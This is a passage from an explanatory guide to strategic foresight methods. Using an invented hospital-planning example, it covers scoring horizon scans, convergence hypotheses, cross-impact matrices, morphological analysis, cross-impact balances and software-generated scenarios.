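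The heart disease panel thought five innovations were at least 50% likely. The reviewers rated two of these forecasts close to correct, one directionally correct and two wrong. This is a much weaker record than 15 out of 17, because the panel earned credit on many of the other forecasts for saying that something probably would not happen. Some of that credit was deserved, since the panel correctly gave little chance of widespread use to two treatments for blocked heart arteries that doctors were enthusiastic about in 2001. Counting only predicted breakthroughs would leave out these correct forecasts.

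Shekelle and Goldman also looked for misses. Their reviewers agreed on three: scans that show Alzheimer's plaques and tangles in a living brain, heart-valve replacement through a catheter, and cardiac resynchronisation therapy, a pacing treatment for heart failure. The number depends on the voting rule, which required a two-thirds majority. The heart disease reviewers proposed 11 candidates, but only two passed. Drug-eluting stents and a new class of blood thinners came close.

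### Back-tests of text-mining classifiers

Researchers who use text mining can check their results without waiting 20 years by running a back-test. They give the software only the documents that existed at some past date, have it classify the signals, and compare its output with what happened later.

Published tests often don't show whether early signals would have been useful as warnings. In *Detecting Emerging Technologies and their Evolution using Deep Learning*, Ebadi, Auger and Gauthier (2022) applied Yoon's word-counting maps to 21,590 publications on hypersonics, the study of flight at more than about five times the speed of sound. They extracted signals from each of three 12-year periods between 1985 and 2020, and senior scientists in the field then checked the 442 signals. This kind of check can show that the terms are sensible, but not that they would have been useful as warnings,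 because the scientists already knew how the field had developed.

A proper back-test on the same data would count how many of the weak signals from 1985–1996 had become strong by 2009–2020, and do the same for terms that were rare in the earlier period but not growing. If 30% of the weak signals became strong, that would be a good result if only 5% of the other rare terms did, but it would show no predictive value if 30% of them did too. Even a good result would show only that people came to use the terms more often, so the test would still need a separate measure of whether the technologies mattered.

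A researcher's knowledge of later events can also bias the test. Ebadi and colleagues chose hypersonics because the field had recently made important advances, a reason scanners in 1985 could not have had. They also tried several time windows and time weights and kept the ones that gave the best results. This is reasonable when building a tool, but to test it, researchers have to fix the settings before seeing the outcomes, or tune them on one field and try them on another.

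Large language models make the leak much worse. If a researcher asks a 2026 model to pick out the weak signals in news articles from 2005, the model's training text includes twenty years of what happened next, so removing later articles from the prompt doesn't help. The researcher has to use documents newer than the model's training data, or save the model's answers now and score them in a few years.

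### What a scan has to record in advance

Vague wording makes it easy to count a forecast as a success. The 2016 conservation scan included artificial superintelligence among its issues. Ten years later, Sutherland and colleagues listed it as having developed rapidly, citing conservationists' use of AI to identify species and analyse images and sound. AI has advanced enormously since 2016, but identifying species is not superintelligence, and the scan gave no test for deciding whether such progress counts. The heart disease panel's forecasts had a similar problem. The panel was certain that magnetic resonance imaging would replace the usual catheter test for blocked arteries. The reviewers marked this wrong, but called the general idea directionally correct because some hospitals were using another kind of scan instead.

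Sutherland and Ockendon find that specific issues, such as invasive lionfish colonising the Atlantic, tend to be the most successful in their scans. Specific issues are also easier to check. A signal can be scored only if someone has written down the event, how to measure it, the level that counts and who will decide. A clerk could check the forecast "At least half of the region's insurers will pay the full hospital rate for care at home within five years", but "Insurers are warming to home care" is too vague to be proved wrong.

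A signal can be counted as a false alarm only if it has a deadline. The three conservation topics that had not emerged after ten years might still emerge after twenty. A scan therefore has to record the date by which each signal should come true. Scanners should expect to get many of these dates wrong. Companies tell England's health scanning centre when they expect to apply for a drug's licence and when they expect to receive it. Doos, Ward and colleagues (2016), in *Accuracy of pharmaceutical company licensing predictions*, compared these dates with the real ones for 123 drugs. The companies were right to within a month for 44% of the applications and 24% of the licences. All 123 drugs received a licence, so the study could measure errors of timing but not false alarms, meaning drugs that were never licensed.

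Hindsight affects which cases people review. Sutherland and colleagues discuss six of the issues from 2016 without explaining their choice, and none of the six simply faded away. The remedy is to save the full list with its date, including the dismissed signals and the scores, and to decide at the same time which signals to review. Reviewing a small sample of the dismissed signals won't find many misses. In the hospital's example, a random 100 of the 888 dismissed signals would contain none of the six misses about half the time. Working backwards, as Shekelle and Goldman did, is more efficient. People who have not seen the scan name the developments that mattered, and someone then checks whether the scanners flagged each one, dismissed it or never came across it.

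Warnings are hardest to score when they help prevent what they warn of. The 2016 conservation scan flagged unregulated fishing in the central Arctic Ocean as the sea ice retreated. An international agreement that took effect in 2021 bans it for at least 16 years. A simple count would treat the warning as a false alarm, though it may have been useful. Sutherland and colleagues accept that nobody can tell whether flagging an issue changed what happened to it. Simpson and colleagues raise the same difficulty about health technologies. The main purpose of an early-warning system is to help control how these technologies spread, so a good system could make its own predictions look less accurate.

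Scanners can partly avoid this by making the warning conditional, for example "unregulated fishing will begin by 2026 unless the Arctic states sign an agreement". If the states sign, the reviewer sets the forecast aside instead of marking it wrong. A log of who received the warning and how they responded would help show whether the scan had any influence. Scanners can also forecast an outcome that the people they warn don't control. Suppose the hospital's planners predict that home care will leave beds in the new wing empty, and the board cancels the wing. The planners can't count empty beds, but they can still check how many patients across the region receive hospital-level care at home.

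## Combining signals into convergence hypotheses

The hospital's planners could be right about each signal, from insurers, devices and nurses, and still build the wrong wing, because the number of patients who leave the wards depends on how the three developments affect one another. A convergence hypothesis is a team's claim about that interaction.

### What practitioners mean by convergence

Consultants increasingly call such interactions "convergences". Future Today Strategy Group, a consultancy led by the futurist Amy Webb, published an annual report on technology trends for nearly two decades, then replaced it in March 2026 with the *Convergence Outlook*. The new report defines a convergence as several trends, forces and uncertainties that interact, with a combined impact "greater and often different in kind than the sum" of their separate effects. According to the group, convergences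 cut across fields, create something new, shift power and value between companies, and are hard to reverse. Rudden's *Convergence is Not the Hard Part* counts ten that Webb mapped for 2026. Webb grouped them under human augmentation, unlimited labour and emotional outsourcing, and set the accompanying scenarios in 2031.

PwC's *When Amara's Law meets horizon X* uses "convergence" differently, to mean that progress in one technology shortens the time another needs, as when AI speeds up error correction in quantum computers. Anyone could check this claim about speed against the dates that forecasters had expected. A claim that the result will be "different in kind" is harder to check, because someone has to decide beforehand what would count as a different kind.

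Future Today Strategy Group also argues that many convergences are now happening at once, which it calls a convergence cycle, and lists seven conditions that make a cycle possible. The table adds a suggested measure for each condition. These measures do not come from the group.

| Condition | A possible measure | Could it be tested? |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies reach operational scale together | Share of firms using each one | Yes, once someone sets a level |
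| The cost of building and testing falls sharply | Price of a standard prototype over time | Yes |
| The existing order loses legitimacy | Surveys of trust in institutions | Partly, since trust in different institutions can move in opposite directions |
| Industry boundaries are porous | Firms' sales outside their original industry | Partly |
| Economic systems are slow to reorganise | Years between a new technology and rules for it | Hardly, since this is true of most periods |
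| Capital concentrates rapidly in emerging sectors | Those sectors' share of new investment | Yes |
| Energy capacity rises to meet demand | Spare generating capacity and power prices | Yes |

Four of the seven conditions could be tested, but the group sets no threshold for any of them and does not say how many must hold. The last condition, that power systems can support rapid expansion without immediate constraint, is already in doubt, because the *Convergence Outlook* also describes an internet breaking up into "energy-constrained" regional blocs.

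The group's historical evidence consists of three periods in which great changes did follow: the industrial revolution, the American-led order after the Second World War and the spread of the internet in the late 1990s. A fair test would also include periods when the conditions held and little happened, just as a scanning team has to keep its dismissed signals. Future Today Strategy Group's *Our Approach* describes ten steps for working with clients. The last includes monitoring signals, but none involves scoring the group's earlier claims. The *Convergence Outlook* may prompt a useful argument in a boardroom, but it is weak evidence that a new cycle has begun.

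### The origins of cross-impact analysis

Analysts were studying how events interact long before consultants began to talk about convergence. In 1966 Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer asked whether forecasts could rest on people's views of how future events might affect one another. Gordon (1994) recalls in *Cross-Impact Method* that they tried the idea out in a game called *Future*. Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company gave away thousands of copies for its hundredth anniversary. Each card gave an event and its probability, and players rolled a twenty-sided die to decide whether it happened. If it did, they turned the card over and read its effects on other events, such as a 10% rise in the probability of event 12 and a 15% fall for event 53. Players could also invest in an event they wanted, but sometimes it was better to invest in another event that would make the first more likely.

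In 1968 Gordon and a colleague, Hayward, programmed a computer to play the game many times. Experts supplied the inputs by estimating how probable each event would become if each of the others happened. The share of plays in which an event occurred became its new probability.

The experts' probability estimates have to be consistent with each other. Suppose they give one event a 50% chance and another a 60% chance. Among 100 imagined futures, between 10 and 50 must then contain both events. If the second event happens, the probability of the first therefore has to lie between 10 in 60 and 50 in 60, or about 17% and 83%. If the experts put that probability at zero, at least one of their judgements is wrong, and they have to work out which. Gordon considered this kind of learning one of the method's main benefits.

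The computer can still return a probability that differs from the experts' estimates. In Gordon's illustration, chemical companies have a 20% chance of seeing declining returns on conventional research, and a 40% chance if governments intervene more in innovation. When he made the intervention certain and ran the program, the probability of declining returns came out at 29%. This is probably because the program takes events in random order, so in about half of the plays it would have determined the outcome for returns before the intervention could affect it. That would give a result near 30%, the midpoint between 20% and 40%.

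Gordon acknowledged that the method takes many judgements. Ten events require 90 judgements about pairs and 40 events require 1,560, and he warned that "the chances for falling asleep before completion are high". He also noted that the method assumes people judge conditional probabilities better than simple ones, which nobody had proved. For convergence, the most important limit is that the method covers only pairs. In the hospital example, no score for the effect of payments on devices, or of devices on payments, can show that both have to be present together. Scoring 20 signals in pairs takes 380 judgements, and scoring how each pair jointly affects each of the other signals would take 3,420 more.

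### An influence matrix for the hospital

Many teams now ask experts for rough scores instead of probabilities. The Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI, 2019) suggests asking how progress towards one target influences progress towards another. One scale it recommends runs from "strongly promoting" to "strongly restricting", and teams commonly number it from +3 to −3. The scale comes from Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle's cross-impact balance method, which builds scenarios from such scores.

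These invented scores show how the hospital's planners might rate their three signals. Each row shows what happens to the other two if that row's signal grows stronger.

| If this grows stronger | A (payment) | B (devices) | C (nurse shortage) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: insurers pay for care at home** | – | +2 | 0 | 2 |
| **B: regulators clear monitoring devices** | +1 | – | −1 | 0 |
| **C: ward nurses are in short supply** | +2 | +1 | – | 3 |

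Payment by insurers gives manufacturers a reason to bring more devices to market (+2). Devices make insurers a little more willing to pay (+1) and ease the nurse shortage because one nurse can watch more patients (−1). The shortage pushes hospitals to ask insurers for alternatives to the ward (+2) and raises demand for devices (+1). The planners think payment draws some nurses away from the wards and also reduces the need for them, so they score its effect on the shortage as 0.

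To count indirect effects, the team multiplies the matrix by itself and adds the result to the original. Each cell of the squared matrix sums the values of the two-step routes from one signal to another, and a route's value is the product of its two scores. For example, payment affects the nurse shortage through devices, and that route has a value of 2 × −1 = −2. The team leaves out routes that lead from a signal back to itself.

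| Direct and two-step effects | A (payment) | B (devices) | C (nurse shortage) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| **B** | −1 | – | −1 | −2 |
| **C** | 3 | 5 | – | 8 |

The nurse shortage now dominates. A word count would probably have classed it as well known but not strong, so the planners have already learned something from the exercise. The effect of devices on payment has also changed from +1 to −1, because devices ease the shortage, which was a main reason for insurers to pay. Ross, Gershenzon and Kleefeld (2026), in *Beyond Consistent Scenarios*, point out that direct scores hide such reversals, and that a team watching only those scores could mistake a passing setback for the failure of a whole transition.

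Payment influences both other signals, but its total is 0 because it promotes devices by 2 and weakens the shortage by 2. If the planners ignored the signs and added up the sizes, the totals would be 4, 2 and 8. Either way, the totals measure influence over the other signals, whereas the board wants to know how many patients will leave the wards. The planners could add a fourth column for that outcome.

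### How much depends on the scoring

Nobody knows how much weight an indirect effect should get. Weitz, Carlsen and colleagues (2017), in *Towards systemic and contextual priority setting for implementing the 2030 Agenda*, scored the 1,122 interactions between 34 of the United Nations' development targets in Sweden. They gave second-order effects half weight because they reasoned that influence weakens with distance. *Linkages between the Sustainable Development Goals and health in Somalia* uses almost the same formula but gives these effects full weight. With half weight, the hospital's totals would be 1, −1 and 5.5. Adding three-step routes to the full-weight version would make them 2, −2 and 11. The order is the same in every version, but whether payment has any net influence depends on which version is used.

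Indirect effects outweigh direct ones in a large matrix because there are so many indirect routes. The most influential Swedish target, effective institutions, had a net influence of 51 from direct effects and 567 with second-order effects included, so about nine-tenths of its score was indirect, even though second-order effects were counted at half weight. Including them left the top three targets the same. Women's participation fell from fourth to seventh and waste reduction rose from joint sixth to fourth, although the fifth to seventh targets were only two points apart, with scores above 360.

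The choice of scale also affects the results. Ross and colleagues note that such scores are only ordinal, so +2 is stronger than +1 but not necessarily twice as strong, yet analysts add them as if the steps were equal. Squaring makes this worse. If the hospital's panel had used a scale from −30 to +30 and multiplied every score by ten, the direct effects would have grown tenfold and the indirect ones a hundredfold, even though the panel's judgements were the same.

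Errors in single scores are a further risk. In the hospital's matrix, changing any one score by a single point leaves the order unchanged, with the shortage first, payment second and devices third, but a larger change can reverse it. The planners assumed that the shortage encourages insurers to pay for care at home, but insurers may see little point in paying for programmes that nobody can staff. If the effect of the shortage on payment is −1 instead of +2, the totals become 1 for devices, 0 for payment and −1 for the shortage. Sensible people could disagree about whether that score is positive or negative.

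A team can look for such scores by changing each one in turn, as Gordon recommended, and spend its time on those that matter. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) describes a more thorough check, in which a program draws a new matrix at random for each run, with more variation where the judgements were less confident. The paper also uses AI models in place of the human panel, which removes the tedium that worried Gordon. But if a panel of either kind is confident in a wrong score, the random draws will stay close to that score, and the results will be wrong but look reliable.

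### The Jabbour study

*Navigating the winds of change* (Jabbour, Davidson and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent attempt to map how weak signals interact. It came from a project by the UN Environment Programme and the International Science Council, a federation of scientific bodies. In 2023, the project sent 6,000 invitations to scientists, campaigners, policy staff and foresight practitioners. In the first round, 790 people from 132 countries each submitted up to three early signs of change, 1,200 in total. Three teams of analysts independently sorted these into 29 clusters. After 42 specialists had tested the clusters against four scenarios for 2050, the project had 280 candidate signals.

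In a second round, 512 of the original respondents rated each candidate's likelihood, impact and time horizon. A signal reached the shortlist if it was in the top quarter for impact and the top half for likelihood, or if at least five people had flagged it as a wild card. An expert panel then picked 20, aiming for a balance of subjects and regions.

In September 2024, 24 panel members scored the effect of every signal on every other from −3 to +3. They gave first scores, received feedback, discussed their differences and moved towards agreement. Jabbour and colleagues squared the matrix and added it to the original, as in the hospital example, and then ranked the signals by how much each influenced the rest. Five came out as the most influential:

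1. Decisions increasingly detached from scientific evidence, which strongly promoted eight other signals.
2. Philanthropy undermining democratic values, which strongly promoted eight and strongly restricted three.
3. An "uninsurable future", in which insurers withdraw from places exposed to disasters.
4. New diseases that pass from animals to people.
5. Places that become uninhabitable.

Eco-anxiety, or distress about the state of the environment, was the signal that the others influenced most.

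Jabbour and colleagues used a bootstrap with 10,000 runs to check which signals were reliably influential. Each run redrew the data at random, allowing repeats, and recalculated the result. A signal that stays near the top in almost every run does not rank highly just because of a few odd scores. But the bootstrap only resamples judgements the panel had already made. If all 24 members wrongly believed that philanthropy fuels fossil-fuel subsidies, every run would contain the error and the result would still look stable. The panel's discussion before the final scoring probably also made the scores more alike, which would make the results look more stable.

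It is therefore unclear whether the influences are real. A panel assembled by an environmental agency and a scientific federation ranked the neglect of scientific evidence first. The panel may be right, but insurers or trade unionists might have filled in the matrix differently. Weitz and colleagues say that different groups using their method may reach different scores, and that every later result depends on those scores. Jabbour and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring is subjective, that people from low-income countries were underrepresented on the panel, and that the matrix is a snapshot without feedback over time.

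Many of the 20 are not weak signals in the usual sense either. The study lists 18 as highly likely and gives six a low score for novelty. One of the six is antimicrobial resistance, which the World Health Organization already counts among the ten biggest threats to global health. The shortlisting rule probably favoured such signals because it rewarded likelihood.

The matrix could still be tested, because it amounts to 380 dated claims about which signals affect which. If someone chose a measure for each signal now, a reviewer in 2030 could check whether the signals that a growing signal is supposed to promote had grown faster than those it is not supposed to affect.

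### Writing a hypothesis that can fail

An influence map shows a team where to look for a convergence. The team still has to write down what it expects to happen, precisely enough for someone to score it later. The hospital's planners could write:

*By the end of 2036 a fifth of the region's inpatient days are delivered at home.*

The sentence has a place, a date and a level, but the planners still have to define what it counts. They might define an inpatient day at home as a day when a patient receives remote monitoring and at least one nurse's visit under a hospital doctor's care. The total should include both ward days and home days. Dividing by ward days alone would make 20 home days for every 100 ward days look like a fifth, when the true share is a sixth.

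The definition also has to match the decision. Home days could rise while the wards stay full if programmes fill up with patients who would never have been admitted. A board deciding on a new wing also needs the number of ward days, and the planners should say how far they expect it to fall.

Even then, the hypothesis describes only an outcome. Home care might reach a fifth because a government ordered it or an epidemic emptied the wards, and the forecast would be right even though the convergence claim was wrong. To test that claim, the planners need to find out whether the signals have more effect together than separately. They could compare similar regions, as in this table of invented figures for the share of inpatient days delivered at home.

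| | Devices rarely used | Devices widely used |
|---|---|---|
| **Insurers don't pay** | 1% | 2% |
| **Insurers pay** | 4% | 15% |

Payment alone adds three points and devices alone add one. If the effects were additive, regions with both would reach 5%. They reach 15%, so the interaction is ten points. This comparison gives "greater than the sum" a definite meaning, which the consultants' definition does not. It doesn't prove that the combination caused the extra ten points, because the regions with both may also be richer or have more willing doctors, but a result of 5% would count heavily against the hypothesis.

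The same comparison could settle the dispute about nurses. Home care should grow faster where the shortage is worst if the shortage drives care at home, but more slowly there if home programmes cannot find staff either. The planners don't have to wait until 2036 for the answer. Until they have it, they should keep both versions as rival hypotheses instead of averaging the scores.

### Counting the same evidence twice

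Three signals that point the same way can make a hypothesis much more likely if the signals are independent. Suppose, with invented figures, that planners first give the hypothesis a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, and that each signal is twice as likely to appear if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Each independent signal then doubles the odds, so three signals bring them to 8 to 4, or 67%.

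Now suppose one government reform caused all three signals by requiring insurers to pay for home care, speeding up the approval of devices and drawing nurses out of the wards. Once the planners know this, they should treat the signals as a single piece of evidence. The odds then double only once, to 2 to 4, which is a probability of 33%. Planners who count the three accurate signals separately are twice as confident as they should be.

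Most cases fall between these two. If the second signal multiplies the odds by only 1.2 once the first is known, and the third multiplies them by 1.1 once the first two are known, the probability is about 40%.

Convergence makes this mistake especially tempting, because the signals in a convergence affect one another by definition. The planners scored payment's effect on devices as +2, so they expect more devices wherever insurers pay. When the devices appear, the planners learn less than they would have from an unrelated signal. Every nonzero score in the matrix marks a pair that the team shouldn't treat as independent. A zero doesn't prove independence, since two signals may have a common cause without affecting each other.

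A common cause can also distort the scores. Two of the five most influential signals in the study by Jabbour and colleagues, uninsurable homes and uninhabitable places, are largely consequences of climate change. Experts who know that the two rise together could easily score one as promoting the other.

Gordon advised analysts to combine closely related events before scoring them. The hospital's planners can do the same by asking whether each new signal would have surprised someone who already knew about the others. If two insurers announce a month apart that they will pay for care at home, and both are following the same government rule, the planners should record the announcements as one signal.

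## Building scenarios

A convergence hypothesis is a single claim about the future, and the hospital's planners could be wrong about it. Before the board funds a building that will stand for decades, it also needs to consider other ways the next ten years might go. Most teams do this in a workshop with the intuitive logics method, which turns a long list of drivers into a few stories, usually four. Morphological analysis and cross-impact balances are more systematic and keep more of the drivers, and researchers have begun to automate parts of the work.

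### Intuitive logics, step by step

The team first writes down a focal question that names the decision, the place and the date. For the hospital, it might be "How many inpatient beds will our region need in 2036, and should we build the new wing?" A question like "What is the future of hospitals?" would not help the planners decide which drivers matter.

The team then lists drivers. The Government Office for Science has participants work through political, economic, social, technological, legal and environmental changes so that they don't overlook a whole area. It also tells them to state the direction of each change, so they would write "Sustained economic growth in China" rather than "The Economy". RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, first builds a conceptual model of the variables and how they relate. This takes extra work, but the hospital's planners could use the model to record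 that payment and devices depend on each other before they rank them separately.

Next, the planners rank the trends by importance and uncertainty. The ageing of the region's population is important but nearly certain, so they include it in every scenario. Whether insurers will pay for home care and whether nurses will stay scarce are both important and uncertain. PHIRI (2023), a European public health project, reported that its foresight trainees struggled with ranking trends and turning them into scenarios, among other things.

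To find the axes, the team takes at least ten important, uncertain drivers and rewrites each as a line between two opposite outcomes. It sorts the lines into two categories, such as technological and social, and people vote for one line in each. The hospital's planners use money and staffing as their categories and choose payment and the supply of nurses.

The two axes give four worlds. Under the timetable in the Government Office for Science's *Scenarios* worksheet, groups spend 15 minutes on each world and another half hour on names, which should share a theme and not reveal which world the team prefers. Someone writes the full stories afterwards. The hospital's worlds, which are invented, might look like this:

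| | Nurses are scarce | Nurses are plentiful |
|---|---|---|
| **Insurers pay for care at home** | *Waiting List*: home programmes can't hire, the wards stay crowded and the network can't staff a new wing | *House Call*: home care grows quickly and the new wing opens half empty |
| **Insurers don't pay** | *Locked Ward*: patients need the beds, but part of the new wing stays shut | *Full House*: the new wing has both patients and staff |

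Finally, the team tests its options in each scenario. A full-size wing pays off only in *Full House*, while a wing built in two stages would lose less in the other three. To judge whether the full-size wing is a bad investment, the board also needs to know how probable *Full House* is.

Teams can make this test more rigorous with numbers. For a study of how British society might change by 2050, the Government Office for Science ran an energy model for each of its scenarios and then examined them in workshops. *Computational Scenario-based Capability Planning* (Abbass, Bender and colleagues, 2009) proposed a method for deciding how many vehicles an army needs. People write the scenarios, then a computer draws many specific cases from each one, looks for cheap, balanced fleets, and scores every fleet on every case. Abbass, Bender and colleagues warn against averaging the results, because each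 case is a possible future, not random noise. They also warn against planning for the worst case, which leads to buying too much. The hospital could test its building plans in the same way, on hundreds of variants of *House Call* instead of one.

### What two axes leave out

Ten uncertain drivers with two outcomes each can combine in 1,024 ways, and a two-by-two matrix shows four of them. There are 45 ways to choose the two axes, so a slightly different vote could produce four quite different scenarios. Whoever writes the stories still has to decide how the other eight drivers turn out, usually without recording the decision.

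The driver missing from the hospital's matrix is monitoring devices. The planners' convergence hypothesis was that payment has a much larger effect where doctors also use the devices widely. In *House Call*, they have to assume either wide or rare use, and the matrix can't show the interaction. Using payment and devices as the axes would show it, but would leave out the nurses, who determine whether the wing can open.

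The case for reducing so drastically is that people have to use the result, and a board can remember and argue about four stories but not 1,024. The number doesn't have to be four, but it should be small enough to use. The Government Office for Science itself published five scenarios in July 2026, running from slower AI progress than people expect to very rapid progress (Global Government Forum, *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*, 2026).

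### Morphological analysis

Morphological analysis keeps all the drivers and removes combinations instead. The team lists the possible states of each driver, and goes through them in pairs to strike out any two that could not occur together. Suppose the hospital's planners use four drivers:

- Insurers pay the full hospital rate, a reduced rate or nothing.
- Doctors use monitoring devices widely or rarely.
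- Nurses are scarce or plentiful.
- The main provider of home care is the network, a competitor or nobody.

These give 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 combinations. The planners decide that no competitor would run a service that insurers don't pay for, that somebody would offer the service if insurers paid the full rate, and that doctors would not use the devices widely without any payment. Each judgement rules out one pair of outcomes, and removing every combination that contains one of these pairs leaves 24.

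Checking pairs saves little work here but a great deal when there are many drivers. Ten drivers with three states each have 59,049 combinations but only 405 pairs of states to check. However, checking pairs can miss conflicts among three states. Scarce nurses are compatible with either a large home programme or fully open wards, but probably not with both at once.

The planners still have to choose a few of the 24 to write up. Because the method removes only what seems impossible, it leaves many combinations that are possible but unlikely to last.

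### Cross-impact balances

Cross-impact balances apply a stricter test, using scores from −3 to +3 like those the planners gave their signals. Weimer-Jehle (2009), in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, explains that a combination passes only if, for every driver, the other drivers favour its chosen state at least as strongly as any alternative.

Regulators have already cleared some monitoring devices, so suppose the open question is whether they will clear the more advanced ones that sicker patients need. The planners score how insurers' decisions affect clearance, and the reverse. The scores are invented.

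| | Effect on clearance | Effect on no clearance |
|---|---|---|
| **Insurers pay** | +2 | −2 |
| **Insurers don't pay** | −1 | +1 |

| | Effect on payment | Effect on non-payment |
|---|---|---|
| **Regulators clear the devices** | +1 | −1 |
| **Regulators don't clear them** | −2 | +2 |

They then check the four combinations, comparing the score of each chosen state with the score of its alternative.

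| Combination | Clearance: chosen state against alternative | Payment: chosen state against alternative | Survives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid and cleared | +2 against −2 | +1 against −1 | Yes |
| Paid, not cleared | −2 against +2 | −2 against +2 | No |
| Cleared, not paid | −1 against +1 | −1 against +1 | No |
| Neither | +1 against −1 | +2 against −2 | Yes |

Only "paid and cleared" and "neither" remain. Morphological analysis would have kept all four combinations, since insurers could ignore a cleared device. Payment and clearance would also make poor axes for a matrix, because two of the four stories would describe worlds that are unstable by the planners' own scores.

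The same two combinations survive if the planners set payment's effects on clearance to zero, because regulators might judge devices on safety regardless of what insurers pay. Clearance then ties in every case, and the payment check alone removes the mixed combinations.

With more drivers, the planners add up the scores that each state receives from all the others. Weimer-Jehle illustrates this with five people who influence one another's opinions. In one combination, Nancy disagrees with a statement. Helen's agreement adds 2 to Nancy's score for agreeing, and Max's disagreement subtracts 1. The combination fails because agreeing scores +1 for Nancy, while disagreeing scores −1. Each person can agree, disagree or be indifferent, and only two of the 243 possible combinations pass.

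Using sums makes the method less sensitive to the choice of scale than the squared matrix in the previous section. Multiplying every score by ten would leave the same survivors, because it would scale both sides of each comparison equally. But the survivors still depend on the experts' scores.

Passing the test means only that a combination would tend to persist once it existed. Suppose insurers pay for the devices but regulators have not cleared them. If the regulators act first, the region ends up with both payment and clearance, and if the insurers give up first, it ends up with neither. The planners' scores don't show which will happen or how long it will take. A region could spend five years in a combination that fails the test, with enough half-empty wards to ruin the hospital's finances, so the planners should examine the rejected combinations before discarding them.

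### Scenarios generated by computer

A cross-impact balance gives the end of a story but not the events that lead to it. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) presents software that generates the events as well. An analyst describes the starting situation, the actions that could occur, the conditions each action requires, its effects, and what each actor wants. The analyst also chooses the drivers and the largest number of events allowed in a story.

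The software searches every sequence of events within the budget and rejects those that break its rules. Each action must serve the actor's aims, respond to someone else or prepare for an action that does one of these. Events must also connect causally, so a story can't include a war that nobody reacts to. The software then returns the largest possible set of the remaining scenarios in which no two end with the same driver values. It therefore optimises for variety of outcomes, regardless of how likely they are.

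Abdelwahed and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version of Shell's exercise, in which the drivers are whether the oil cartel holds together and whether war breaks out. With three events, Polyscene finds two scenarios. In one, war breaks out, an importing country resupplies its ally, and the cartel responds with an embargo. In the other, the cartel splits and the importer's economy grows.

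They then set the software to 1 January 2021 and compared its scenarios with events up to 1 January 2026. The first case covered China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States, with 65 types of action and 15 pairs of countries that could go to war. With a budget of five events, Polyscene found eight outcomes in 8.4 seconds on a laptop. Five pairs went to war in at least one outcome. Three of those five fought in reality (Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States), and none of the other ten pairs did.

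The news data that Polyscene started from already marked seven of the 15 pairs as hostile or tense, including all three that went to war, so the search only narrowed seven candidates to five. That is a much smaller achievement than finding the three wars by picking five pairs from all 15, which would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. Abdelwahed and colleagues also built the model after the wars, with the benefit of hindsight, and they present the comparison as an illustration, not a separate test. The path to war can also be odd. In the Russia–Ukraine scenario, Ukraine appeals to Iran for support, although the starting data had Iran as hostile to Ukraine.

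The second case covered shipping disruption on four routes, through the Suez Canal, the Panama Canal, Baltimore's port and the Strait of Hormuz. Polyscene produced three outcomes for each route, 12 in all. Three came true, and eight did not. Abdelwahed and colleagues leave out the twelfth, the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal, because they had used that event to set the model's thresholds.

The Suez scenarios missed the factory stoppages of January 2024, when Tesla, Volvo, Suzuki and Michelin stopped work at European plants because parts or materials were late. In the model, a stoppage takes more events than the limit allowed, and even seven were too few. The Panama scenario correctly had ships diverting, but it would have led a planner to prepare for a blockage and a detour around South America. The real cause was drought, and the shipping company Maersk moved containers across Panama by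 rail, which the model didn't include.

Abdelwahed and colleagues compare their method, Polyscene, with IBM's Scenario Planning Advisor. Analysts using IBM's tool describe causes and estimate how likely they are. The software then looks for the most likely explanations of observed risks and groups similar ones into scenarios. It therefore favours likely futures, while Polyscene gives equal weight to every future it can reach.

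Language models can also take the experts' role. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, one model played five experts on Germany's energy transition. They chose 15 factors with three states each and scored how each state affects every state of the other factors, 1,890 scores in all. A program then ran 10,000 simulations of the years to 2050, and ten simulated stakeholders chose one pathway from four candidates. The simulated experts also added a rule that high public acceptance strengthens the effect of fast permits on building the electricity grid. Scores for pairs can't capture this three-way interaction.

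The record of the discussions is more than 250,000 words long, so a reader can look up the reason for any score. But all five experts were the same model, and its instructions required them to agree eventually. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between five people who know different things. Putting the same question to a human panel and comparing the scores would be a useful test.

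### How to judge a set of scenarios

Abdelwahed and colleagues turn five of the literature's criteria for a good set of scenarios into rules that a computer can check.

- A scenario is plausible if it could happen, even if it is unlikely.
- It is consistent if its parts can be true together.
- It is relevant if it bears on the decision.
- It is challenging if it differs from what the organisation expects.
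- The set is differentiated if its scenarios end in different places and are not variations on one story.

Plausibility is the easiest criterion to misjudge, because people tend to find familiar futures plausible. The NASA managers who rejected scenarios about commercial spaceflight thought they were being realistic. A team can guard against this by asking sceptics to name an event in the scenario that could not happen. If they can't name one, they probably consider the scenario unlikely rather than impossible.

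Consistency is easier to check but does not guarantee a good story. According to the study with simulated experts, a pathway can pass the balance check and still combine things that are hard to explain together.

Polyscene's rules for relevance and challenge may be too strict. The software rejects any story in which the organisation's main concern is unchanged at the end or the drivers turn out as expected. For the hospital, this could exclude the future in which the wards stay full. The board has to see that future because it is the main argument for building the wing.

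Scenarios also need to differ in what they imply for the decision. If the same building plan did best in all four of the hospital's scenarios, either the choice is easy or the planners left out the scenarios that make it hard. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) advises planners to concentrate on plausible, consequential and challenging scenarios, particularly those that nobody has adequately prepared for, and not to debate precise probabilities. This is sensible advice for finding gaps in a plan, but it is less helpful to a board that must choose one building.

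### How long it takes

The official British scenario workshop lasts three hours and 20 minutes and follows a session of about two hours on drivers of change. Elsewhere, the Government Office for Science suggests at least four or five hours, or six online, with at least eight to 12 people. Neither time estimate includes horizon scanning or writing the stories.

Real projects usually take longer. In *Exploring How Experience and Learning Curves Decrease the Time Invested*, Ramirez, Bhatti and Tapinose (2019) surveyed graduates of an executive course on scenario planning and analysed 128 exercises, at least half of which lasted more than a month.

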